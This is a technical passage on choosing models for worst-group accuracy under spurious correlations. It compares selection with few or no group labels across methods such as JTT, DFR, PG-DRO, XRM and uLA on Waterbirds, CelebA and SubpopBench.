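A search compares many models and keeps the one with the highest validation score, which favors models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose that 50 models all have a true accuracy of 85% on a group with 14 validation examples. Each has about a 10% chance of classifying all 14 correctly. If their errors are independent, about five of them will score 100%, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The selected model's validation score would then overstate its accuracy on the group by 15 points, and it would be no more accurate there than the other 49.

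The published test accuracy doesn't inherit this error, because it comes from different images. The harm is that the search picks a worse model than it could have. Suppose that the candidates' true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the validation noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The expected true accuracy of the best-scoring model out of k exceeds the average by

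$$e_k\,\tau\cdot\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

where e_k is again the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. Without noise the gain would be e_kτ, so the fraction is the share of the possible gain that survives. It does not depend on the number of trials.

| Rare validation examples | σ, points | Share of the gain kept if τ = 3 | Share kept if τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 3.1 | 70% | 98% |
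| 14 | 9.5 | 30% | 84% |
| 7 | 13.5 | 22% | 74% |

The number of labels needed therefore depends on how much the candidate models differ. If a search produces models that differ by tens of points, a handful of rare examples captures most of the possible gain. If the models are all within a few points of each other, selecting with even the full Waterbirds validation set loses almost a third of that gain. These calculations treat the models' errors as independent, but in practice the errors overlap, so the noise is less harmful than the table suggests.

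Choosing an epoch adds more candidates. Saving the model after every epoch in 50 runs of 300 epochs produces 15,000 models to score, although scores from neighboring epochs are closely related.

### Experiments with fewer labels

Liu and colleagues retuned JTT using worst-group accuracy on smaller and smaller subsets of the validation sets. The counts of rare examples below are those that proportional sampling would give.

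| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy | Blond men | CelebA, worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 86.7 | 182 | 81.1 |
| 1/5 | 27 | 84.0 | 36 | 81.1 |
| 1/10 | 13 | 86.9 | 18 | 81.1 |
| 1/20 | 7 | 76.0 | 9 | 82.2 |

JTT did as well with 119 labeled Waterbirds images as with all 1,199, and as well with 993 labeled CelebA images as with all 19,867. The three identical CelebA results suggest that the search kept picking the same model, which is plausible because JTT had a small grid of settings with very different results. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell with one fifth of the validation set and recovered with one tenth, so luck in drawing the subset probably matters too, but Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary over repeated draws. Accuracy dropped again on Waterbirds with one twentieth of the set, according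 to the paper's figures, although the caption attributes this drop to CelebA.

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set had about as many waterbirds on land as a full-sized skewed set would, so a skewed set might also have been enough to tune JTT. A finer search, such as one over 50 ERM configurations, would probably need more examples.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead starts with no group labels and adds a few. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when 2%, 5%, 10% or all of the group labels were available for model selection.

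| Method | Waterbirds, 2% | 5% | 10% | All | CelebA, 2% | 5% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 73.9 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| LfF | 58.9 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 40.4 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 |

With 10% of the validation labels, all three methods came within about 2 points of their fully labeled results. With 2%, JTT recovered about half of the worst-group accuracy it loses without group labels on Waterbirds, and two thirds on CelebA. CVaR DRO recovered only 16% on Waterbirds and 22% on CelebA.

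However, the experiment changed both the number of labels and the weight given to worst-group accuracy. The selection score was a weighted mean of average accuracy on the whole validation set and worst-group accuracy on the labeled part, with the share of available labels as the weight on the latter. At 2%, worst-group accuracy was noisy and had little effect on the score. A researcher with the same few labels could have given worst-group accuracy more weight, so the results at 2% and 5% may underestimate what those labels can do. The caption describes the labels as part of the training data, but the text describes using them for model selection.

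LaBonte and colleagues report that their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), is robust even when its settings are chosen with only 1% of the group labels, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. SELF finds the held-out examples on which the final ERM model and an early-stopped copy disagree most, obtains their class labels, and continues training only the network's last layer on them. It uses group labels only to choose the settings.

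Six validation images are too few to measure worst-group accuracy. A random draw of six from Waterbirds would contain no waterbird on land about half the time, and a draw of 99 from CelebA would contain no blond man about 40% of the time. SELF probably does well with so few labels because its settings make little difference. A version that trained on randomly chosen examples reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.0% for the best version. SELF's results are therefore weak evidence of how many labels a method with more sensitive settings, such as JTT or group DRO, would need.

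Class labels can reduce the number of group labels needed to find rare examples. The CelebA validation set has 3,056 blond people, 182 of them men, so annotating gender only for the blond people would take 3,056 labels instead of 19,867. This works only if the researcher already knows which class contains the worst group.

### Training on the validation labels

Some methods that need group labels only for validation data also fit parameters on those labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the simplest example. As LaBonte and colleagues describe it, the original procedure has four steps:

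1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training set.
2. Take half of the group-labeled validation set, keep every example from its smallest group, and randomly discard examples from the other groups until all are the same size.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the inputs to its last layer, known as features.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features by logistic regression, averaging over ten random subsets. Use the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty.

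DFR is based on the idea that an ERM network already learns features of the bird as well as of the background, but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. DFR therefore refits that layer, without using any group labels on the training set. In the published results that LaBonte and colleagues collected, it reached 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 90.6% for group DRO.

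The balanced Waterbirds validation set again helps. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half the validation set without balancing groups or classes, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds but only 41.9% on CelebA. Balancing the groups raised these figures to 92.4% and 87.0%. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds came from the validation images themselves, while on CelebA it depended on knowing the groups or at least the classes.

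They also varied the amount of rare data in the retraining set, replacing rare examples with others from the same class so that the total stayed constant. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with about two. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, cutting the rare data to 2.5% of the original amount lowered worst-group accuracy by only about a point. JTT kept its accuracy on CelebA with about nine blond men, so fitting a classifier there requires more of them than choosing among JTT models does.

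The retraining examples have to be new to the network. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on the original training images, balancing only the classes, Waterbirds accuracy was 71.0%, no better than the 72.6% before retraining. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, attribute this to memorization. The network has already fitted the rare training images individually, so their features don't generalize well to new images from the same group.

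CROIS applies group DRO only to the last layer and trains the rest of the network by ERM on data without group labels. It splits the group-labeled data, which other methods use only for model selection, into one part for retraining the last layer and another for selection. Restricting group DRO to one linear layer makes it less able to overfit small groups.

A second approach uses the labeled validation data to guess the groups in the training set. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) trains a model to predict the attribute, assigns each training example to a group accordingly, and then runs group DRO. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the uncertainty in these guesses. Their method, PG-DRO, estimates the probability π_{ig} that training example i belongs to group g and minimizes

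$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{ig}$$

The class is known, so only the attribute is uncertain. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is ordinary group DRO with the group adjustment. Ghosal and Li compare worst-group accuracy at two settings, all the validation labels and 5% of them, and take the JTT and SSA figures from the paper that introduced SSA.

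| Method | Use of the validation labels | Waterbirds, all labels | Waterbirds, 5% | CelebA, all labels | CelebA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Selection only | 86.7 | 76.0 | 81.1 | 82.2 |
| SSA | Fitting an attribute model, selection | 89.0 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| PG-DRO | Fitting an attribute model, selection | 91.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

With the same 60 or so labeled Waterbirds images, PG-DRO was 13.2 points ahead of JTT. One likely reason is that every labeled image helps a model learn to tell water from land, but only the seven or so waterbirds on land help measure accuracy on that group. Training a model to predict the attribute can make better use of a small labeled set than using the set only for model selection, at least when the attribute is as easy to recognize as a background.

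Ghosal and Li call their comparison fair because all these methods had the same amount of group information. However, JTT used the group labels only to choose among trained models, while PG-DRO also used them to build its training objective. The gap between their results therefore reflects both the methods and how each used the labels. A closer comparison for PG-DRO would be an ERM network with its last layer refitted on the same labels. DFR, which uses this kind of refitting, has published results of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, both within a point of PG-DRO's.

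In Ghosal and Li's experiments on CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy with 988 group labels. Group DRO, which needs labels for all 182,637 training and validation images, reached 88.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs. On Waterbirds, the full validation set has a fifth as many images to label as the training and validation sets together, but a researcher who couldn't control the backgrounds would have to label several times as many images to find 133 waterbirds on land.

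## Choosing models without any group labels

Without group labels, researchers can still use class labels to compute average accuracy and other scores. Such a score is useful if it ranks the candidate models in roughly the same order as worst-group accuracy, even if the values differ. The simplest alternative to average accuracy is worst-class accuracy, which treats each class as a group. More elaborate methods infer groups from the data and measure accuracy on the worst one.

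### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class, and the accuracy on a class is a weighted average over the groups in it:

$$S_{\mathrm{class}}(\theta)=\min_{y}\ \mathrm{Acc}_y(\theta;D_{\mathrm{val}}),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_y=\sum_a q_{a\mid y}\,\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}$$

Here q_{a|y} is the share of class y's validation examples that have attribute a. A rare group affects class accuracy in proportion to its share of the class, not its share of the whole dataset. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA validation set but 6% of the blond people in it. If accuracy on blond men rises by 10 points, accuracy on the blond class rises by 0.6 points and average accuracy by 0.09 points.

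A weight of 6% is still small, so worst-class accuracy can work on a dataset like CelebA mainly because groups in a rare class tend to improve together. A model that seldom predicts "blond" misses many blond women as well as most blond men, and correcting this improves accuracy for both groups. The next table compares two hypothetical models on data with roughly CelebA's proportions.

| | Share of data | Model A | Model B |
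|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 85% | 98 | 93 |
| Blond women | 14% | 80 | 95 |
| Blond men | 1% | 40 | 75 |
| Average accuracy | | 94.9 | 93.1 |
| Worst-class accuracy | | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 40 | 75 |

Model A has higher average accuracy, but model B has higher worst-class accuracy and is much better on blond men. Nearly all of B's advantage on the blond class, however, comes from the women. If B classified only 40% of blond men correctly, as A does, its worst-class accuracy would be 91.3%, and selecting by worst-class accuracy would still pick B.

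The rule fails when the classes are equally large and the shortcut is wrong equally often in each. For example, two classes might each have 1,000 validation examples, 950 of which have the attribute that usually goes with their class.

| | Share of data | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group, either class | 47.5% each | 94 | 98 |
| Rare group, either class | 2.5% each | 84 | 40 |
| Average accuracy | | 93.5 | 95.1 |
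| Worst-class accuracy | | 93.5 | 95.1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 84 | 40 |

Worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy here, and both are higher for the model that misclassifies 60% of the rare examples. A gain of 4 points on the common groups would outweigh a loss of up to 76 points on the rare ones.

### The SubpopBench tests

Yang and colleagues tested worst-class selection in SubpopBench, their benchmark of 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and dataset, they drew 16 random configurations, used the validation data to select one, and reran it with three random seeds. They did this both with and without attribute labels, training more than 10,000 models in total.

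They also compared stopping rules based on scores that need no group labels. For each score and training run, they took the checkpoint that scored highest on the validation set and measured how far its worst-group test accuracy fell below that of the run's best checkpoint. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. "Class gap" is the difference between the shares of the most and least common classes in the training data, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies.

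| Dataset | Class gap, points | In the main results | Loss, worst-class | Loss, balanced | Loss, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 97 | No | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 81 | Yes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| CheXpert | 80 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| CelebA | 70 | Yes | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 | Yes | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 54 | No | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
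| MIMIC-CXR | 20 | Yes | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 13 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| NICO++ | 3 | No | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| MultiNLI | 0 | No | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 0 | No | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Living17 | 0 | No | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average, six in the main results | | | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |
| Average, all twelve | | | 2.4 | 3.4 | 10.2 |

Stopping by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy helps most on datasets with very uneven classes, as expected from the argument about rare classes. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, about 90% of training images belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class has about 90% overall accuracy and zero worst-class accuracy. Stopping by overall accuracy on CheXpert lost 30.9 points of worst-group accuracy, compared with 0.4 points when stopping by worst-class accuracy. On the six datasets with a class gap of 20 points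 or less, using worst-class accuracy reduced the loss by at most 4.2 points.

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy looks better in Yang and colleagues' main results than across all 12 of their datasets. It beats choosing by overall accuracy by an average of 13.2 points on the six datasets in the main results, but by 2.4 on the six that appear only in the appendix, which include Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Worst-class accuracy was still the best of the 14 scores they compared on 10 of the 12 datasets.

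CXRMultisite is an exception to the pattern. It combines X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. Pneumonia appears in only about 1.5% of the images, but choosing models by worst-class accuracy still lost 6.9 points. This is probably because pneumonia patients from the mostly healthy source make up only about a tenth of the pneumonia class, so accuracy on the class can be high even when accuracy on these patients is low.

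Waterbirds also makes the rule look better than it is, but for a different reason. Its validation set is balanced, so waterbirds on land have ten times the weight in worst-class accuracy that they would have in a random split. The small loss of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform with an ordinary validation set.

A related rule, choosing the model with the smallest difference between class accuracies, is less reliable. Li and colleagues lost little when they used it to select JTT models. In SubpopBench, it lost 27.2 points on NICO++, which has 60 classes, and 5.7 on MultiNLI, more than selecting by overall accuracy did. The rule can favor poor models because a model that is equally bad on every class has no difference between its class accuracies.

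The losses also vary from run to run. On CelebA, worst-class stopping lost 5.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Not all of that loss comes from the missing group labels, because it is measured against the best checkpoint on the test set, which selection by worst-group validation accuracy would probably also have missed fairly often.

### When the configuration is chosen too

The losses above concern only the choice of stopping point. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose both the configuration and the checkpoint, hiding the validation attributes lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average. By contrast, the seven methods Idrissi and colleagues tested lost 10 to 24 points when models were selected by average accuracy.

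Some of the difference may come from which models each search produced. For image networks, the SubpopBench search covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and batch sizes from 64 to 128, while Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM model on Waterbirds had a batch size of 4 and a worst-group accuracy of 85.5%. In SubpopBench, ERM reached 69.1% on Waterbirds whether Yang and colleagues selected it by worst-class validation accuracy or directly by worst-group accuracy on the test set. Their search hadn't produced a model as good as Idrissi and colleagues', so selecting without group labels couldn't have missed one.

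Two of the twelve datasets, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no attribute labels. Their groups are their classes, so hiding attributes doesn't lower worst-group accuracy on them. If the published average drop includes these two datasets, it understates the average drop on the other ten.

Some individual losses are also much larger than the average. Yang and colleagues trained ERM on Waterbirds from 11 pretrained networks and selected each model once by worst-group and once by worst-class validation accuracy. ERM does not use attributes in training, so only the selection score differs. Results were 1.8 points lower on average with worst-class selection. Seven were identical, but two fell by 9.5 and 13.9 points, and one rose by 5.6.

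Worst-class accuracy is a much better default than average accuracy when classes are uneven, and it takes no extra work to compute. These experiments don't show how much accuracy it would lose in a search as varied as Idrissi and colleagues' 50 configurations, where the candidates differ more and a poor choice could lower accuracy further.

### Groups from clustering

When the failing group is hidden inside a class, a selection score has to split the class somehow. GramClust, the method of Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, splits it by visual style. They first train an image network on the classes for one epoch. For each image, they then compute a Gram matrix from one of the network's layers:

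$$G(x)=\frac{1}{M}\,\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

The layer's output φ(x) has one row for each of M positions in the image and one column for each feature the layer detects. Each entry of G measures how strongly two features occur together, averaged over positions. G therefore captures texture and color more than layout, which should help distinguish backgrounds.

Roburin and colleagues use these matrices to group the training images into two clusters, then assign each validation image to one of the clusters. Each combination of class and cluster is a pseudo-group. They train with group DRO on the pseudo-groups and select the configuration with the highest accuracy on the worst pseudo-group in the validation set.

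GramClust reached 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.9% and 85.7% for group DRO with true groups. When Roburin and colleagues trained GramClust with the hyperparameters that Sagawa and colleagues had found using group labels, it scored 85.3% and 77.9%, so selecting hyperparameters by pseudo-groups did no worse. The comparison is lenient, though, because those hyperparameters suited group DRO on the true groups and may not suit the clusters.

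The published validation results on CelebA are better evidence for the method than those on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, selecting among nine settings by pseudo-group accuracy led to the same penalty and learning rate that Sagawa and colleagues had used. That setting also had the highest average validation accuracy, so the clusters weren't needed to find it. On CelebA, the setting with the highest average accuracy of the four tried (94.6%) had only 53.5% accuracy on its worst pseudo-group. Selecting by pseudo-groups instead led to a setting with 86.0% on the worst pseudo-group and 93.2% on average.

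Clustering fails as a selection rule if the clusters follow a property unrelated to the model's mistakes. Features from a different network and layer gave group DRO much worse groups to train on, with 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. Roburin and colleagues compared layers by how well the clusters matched the true attributes on the validation set, and chose the one with the best match, 93.4% on Waterbirds. GramClust needs no group labels to run, but its designers used them to decide what to cluster. Someone with a new kind of data couldn't check that choice in the same way without group labels.

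### Groups from a biased model's mistakes

Another way to split a class is to train a model that relies on the shortcut and see which examples it gets wrong. If a biased model classifies a waterbird as a landbird, the bird is probably on land. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang proposed a validation score of this kind in 2021, using networks they stopped training early. If training runs too long, the network starts to classify the rare examples correctly, and its mistakes no longer identify them.

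Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, try to reduce that risk by limiting what the biased model can learn. Their method, uLA, has four steps:

1. Start with a pretrained network. For CelebA they pretrain it on the training images without any labels, and for Waterbirds they use one pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection.
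2. Keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on top of it to predict the class. Its prediction b(x) takes the place of the attribute.
3. Train the final model from the same pretrained network, adding a term for how common each class is among training examples with the same biased prediction.
4. Choose the hyperparameters and checkpoint by accuracy on groups formed from the true class and the biased prediction.

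The final model h has parameters θ, and its training probabilities are

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid b(x))\big)$$

The added term already accounts for what the biased prediction indicates about the class, so h has to learn from whatever else distinguishes the classes. Tsirigotis and colleagues drop the term when predicting on new data. The hyperparameter η sets the strength of the adjustment, and η = 0 gives ERM.

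The selection score for Waterbirds and CelebA is

$$S_{\mathrm{bias}}(\theta)=\min_{y,b}\ \mathrm{Acc}\big(\theta;\{(x_i,y_i)\in D_{\mathrm{val}}:\ y_i=y,\ b(x_i)=b\}\big)$$

For tasks with more classes, the score is the average over the groups instead of the minimum. The score becomes less informative when the biased model fits nearly every example, because hardly any examples are left in the groups where its prediction differs from the class. The score then approaches ordinary validation accuracy.

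Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which each class comes with a particular type of image corruption in 99% of the training examples. They compared the validation score with test accuracy averaged over the true groups, across many hyperparameter settings. The correlation was 0.82 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) when they pretrained the biased model without labels and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when they trained it with ordinary supervision. The two intervals overlap slightly.

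uLA reached 86.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where its standard deviation over five runs was 3.7 points. Logit correction, the method it builds on, reached 90.5% and 88.1% when its developers selected models with group labels. The two methods differ in more than selection, so the gaps of 4.4 and 1.6 points are only a rough guide to the cost of label-free selection. Tsirigotis and colleagues list 78.5% and 78.9% for the method of Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, compared with 86.7% and 77.8% for those authors' ERM model selected with group labels.

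The hyperparameter search for uLA was fairly large, with 128 random configurations on Waterbirds and 64 on CelebA. The selected Waterbirds configuration had four of its five hyperparameters at the edge of the allowed range, so a different range could change the result. Tsirigotis and colleagues also used true attribute labels to check that the image transformations in pretraining hadn't removed information about the attribute. The biased model needs that information to serve its purpose, and a user without attribute labels would have no direct way to check that it was still there.

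Group labels don't always help with model selection. Tsirigotis and colleagues also built a task with photographs of a robotic arm holding colored shapes, in which some combinations of shape and color appear only in the test set. A validation score can't measure accuracy on combinations missing from the validation set. With half of the combinations missing, group DRO with full labels averaged 46.0% accuracy over all combinations, ERM 47.7% and uLA 80.5%. But Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's gain on this task to pretraining, not to success in identifying the color.

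### Letting two networks reinforce each other's mistakes

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, try to make the biased model rely on the shortcut even more. Their method, XRM, randomly divides the training data between two networks and trains each on its own half. During training, each network also classifies the half it doesn't train on. If it confidently disagrees with an example's label, XRM may replace the label with the network's prediction, and the other network then trains on the new label. Let p be the highest probability that the network gives to any of the n classes. The probability of adopting its prediction as the label is

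$$\Big(p-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes, when a network predicts the other class with confidence p, XRM changes the label with probability 2p − 1. It therefore never changes a label on a 50–50 guess, but does so 80% of the time when the network is 90% confident. Networks tend to learn shortcuts early, so their first confident mistakes are mostly on examples where the shortcut fails. Changing those labels makes the shortcut fit the training data better, and both networks come to rely on it more.

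After training, XRM puts every training and validation example into one of two sets, depending on whether at least one network predicts a class other than the example's original label. Pezeshki and colleagues combine these sets with the classes to form groups, which they use for both training and model selection. They select the configuration of the two networks that ends with the most changed labels.

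This rule lets XRM run without group labels, but Pezeshki and colleagues supported it with evidence from Waterbirds, where the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. The correlation might be weaker on a dataset with many wrong labels or difficult examples, because a network can confidently misclassify those without relying on a shortcut.

Their experiments also separate XRM's effect on selection from its effect on training. They compared three kinds of groups: the classes alone, human-labeled groups and XRM groups. ERM trains on the class labels but ignores the groups, so its results differ across the three only because of selection. With the classes alone, the selection score is worst-class accuracy.

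| Dataset | ERM, class labels | ERM, human groups | ERM, XRM groups | Group DRO, class labels | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
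| Average | 64.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

Selecting ERM by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.9 points on average, broadly in line with the SubpopBench results. There was no drop on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced, and a drop of 6.8 points on CivilComments. Selecting with XRM groups instead recovered only 0.8 of the 2.9 points, and on CivilComments it did worse than selecting by worst-class accuracy.

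Group DRO scored 12.7 points higher with XRM groups than with classes, and nearly as high as with human labels. Most of this gain probably comes from training on better groups, since the same groups helped very little when Pezeshki and colleagues used them only to select ERM models. Using class labels also changes group DRO's training objective, so worst-class selection alone does not explain its low scores with those labels.

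The near-match with human labels does not hold for every training method. Averaged over the same four datasets, group reweighting did 2.3 points worse with XRM groups than with human groups, and group subsampling did 4.8 points worse. On CivilComments, subsampling scored 71.1% with human groups and 44.6% with XRM groups. Across all seven datasets, group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM groups and 70.1% with human groups, but when one dataset of colored digits is excluded, human groups are ahead by 0.5 points.

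### Identical training data, opposite answers

The colored digits also show a limit that applies to every label-free rule. Pezeshki and colleagues trained on data in which a digit's shape agreed with the class 75% of the time and its color 85%. At test time, the color's relationship to the class reversed in one version of the task, and the shape's reversed in another. The pooled training data have the same statistics in both versions. The table gives average test accuracy.

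| Method | Shape stays reliable | Color stays reliable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37 | 85 |
| XRM with group DRO | 71 | 57 |
| Best possible using only the reliable feature | 75 | 85 |

XRM gains 34 points when color is misleading and loses 28 when color is the feature to use. The data look the same in both cases, so no score computed from these inputs and class labels can distinguish them, and a researcher has to bring in an assumption from outside the data. XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the misleading one. GramClust assumes that misleading features appear in an image's style, and worst-class accuracy assumes that the failing group lowers the accuracy of its whole class. These assumptions happen to suit Waterbirds and CelebA fairly well, so good results there don't show that a rule will work on a problem whose weakness is unknown.

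### Worst-class selection in newer work

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use worst-class accuracy to select models for a method that needs no group labels. They start with an ERM network and retrain its last layer twice on half of the validation set. The first retraining estimates how uncertain the model is about each example:

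$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(e_k(x)+1\big)}$$

Here K is the number of classes and e_k(x) ≥ 0 is the model's evidence for class k. The uncertainty u(x) is 1 when there is no evidence for any class, and it falls as evidence accumulates. The second retraining samples the classes equally and gives each correctly classified example a weight of 1 and each misclassified example a weight of u(x). Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting the misclassified examples, but u(x) can't exceed 1, so the published formula never gives them more weight than the correctly classified ones. Among the misclassified examples, it gives more weight to the uncertain ones.

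The method uses the other half of the validation set to select models by worst-class accuracy. Selected this way, its models reached worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. Ye and colleagues list 92.9%, 88.3%, 70.8% and 81.8% on the same datasets for DFR, which uses group labels to balance the validation data it retrains on.

The Waterbirds result depends partly on the balanced validation images, which the method uses for training as well as selection. LaBonte and colleagues had already reached 88.0% by retraining the last layer on half of those images without any further balancing. The CelebA result is stronger evidence, because the same unbalanced retraining gave only 41.9% there. Ye and colleagues also studied how the method's main hyperparameters affect worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Based on those results, they recommend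 shorter schedules for one of the penalties on datasets with severe group imbalance, but a user without group labels wouldn't know how severe the imbalance was.

### Comparing label-free and group-label scores

The next table puts each label-free result beside the closest published result that used group labels. All numbers are worst-group test accuracies.

| Label-free result | Waterbirds | CelebA | Comparison with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
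|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst-class selection (Pezeshki and colleagues) | 66.4 | 54.3 | Same ERM, human groups | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| GramClust, pseudo-group selection | 85.3 | 80.3 | GramClust, 2019 hyperparameters | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| uLA, biased-model score | 86.1 | 86.5 | Logit correction | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| Group DRO, XRM groups | 88.1 | 89.1 | Group DRO, human groups | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Evidential Alignment, worst-class selection | 92.2 | 84.4 | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 |

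Only the ERM row isolates the effect of model selection, because the training method and the search stay the same. Its losses are small, but they are measured against an ERM baseline far below the 85.5% and 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues found with group labels and a wider search. The other rows suggest that a complete label-free method can come within about 5 points of a similar method with group labels on these two datasets, and sometimes match it. They don't show that replacing only the selection score in an existing method would lose as little accuracy.

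Some published tables also list results as label-free when the models were selected using group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues mark ERM as using no group labels in validation, but their ERM scores, 72.6% and 47.2%, match those reported by Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM by worst-group validation accuracy. An ERM model selected without group labels might have done worse, which would make uLA's lead over ERM larger than it appears.

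Ye and colleagues similarly list LfF as needing no validation group labels, with 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. These figures also match what Liu and colleagues got by tuning LfF with group labels. When they tuned it by average accuracy, it did far worse.

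## What group DRO gains when label access and search are equal

Group DRO usually still beats ERM on worst-group accuracy when both methods get the same number of trials and the same model selection rule. The size of its lead depends mostly on whether it can train on the real groups. In SubpopBench, where Yang and colleagues gave each of 20 algorithms 16 random trials, the lead averages 13.0 points across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments with group labels and 2.7 points without them.

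### Training on classes instead of groups

The main SubpopBench results use no group labels for training or validation. Group DRO therefore treats each class as a group, and the reported model is the one with the highest worst-class validation accuracy. The last column shows class resampling, which is ordinary training with every class drawn equally often.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO on classes | Difference | Class resampling |
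|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | +4.0 | 70.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | +10.7 | 74.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | −1.7 | 61.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | −2.3 | 66.8 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 | 81.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | −0.4 | 77.7 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | −3.9 | 30.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | −1.2 | 67.5 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 83.7 | +3.3 | 82.6 |
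| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 59.2 | +9.1 | 55.0 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | +33.0 | 74.3 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 31.1 | +3.4 | 31.4 |
| Average | 59.9 | 64.5 | +4.6 | 64.3 |

Group DRO's 33.0-point lead on CheXpert accounts for 2.75 points of its 4.6-point average lead across the 12 datasets. Its lead on the other eleven averages 2.0 points. Group DRO does worse than ERM on five datasets, though most of these losses are small compared with the variation between seeds. Class resampling comes within 0.2 points of group DRO on average and almost matches it on CheXpert. Classifier retraining, which trains the network normally and then retrains only its last layer with balanced classes, averages 66.1.

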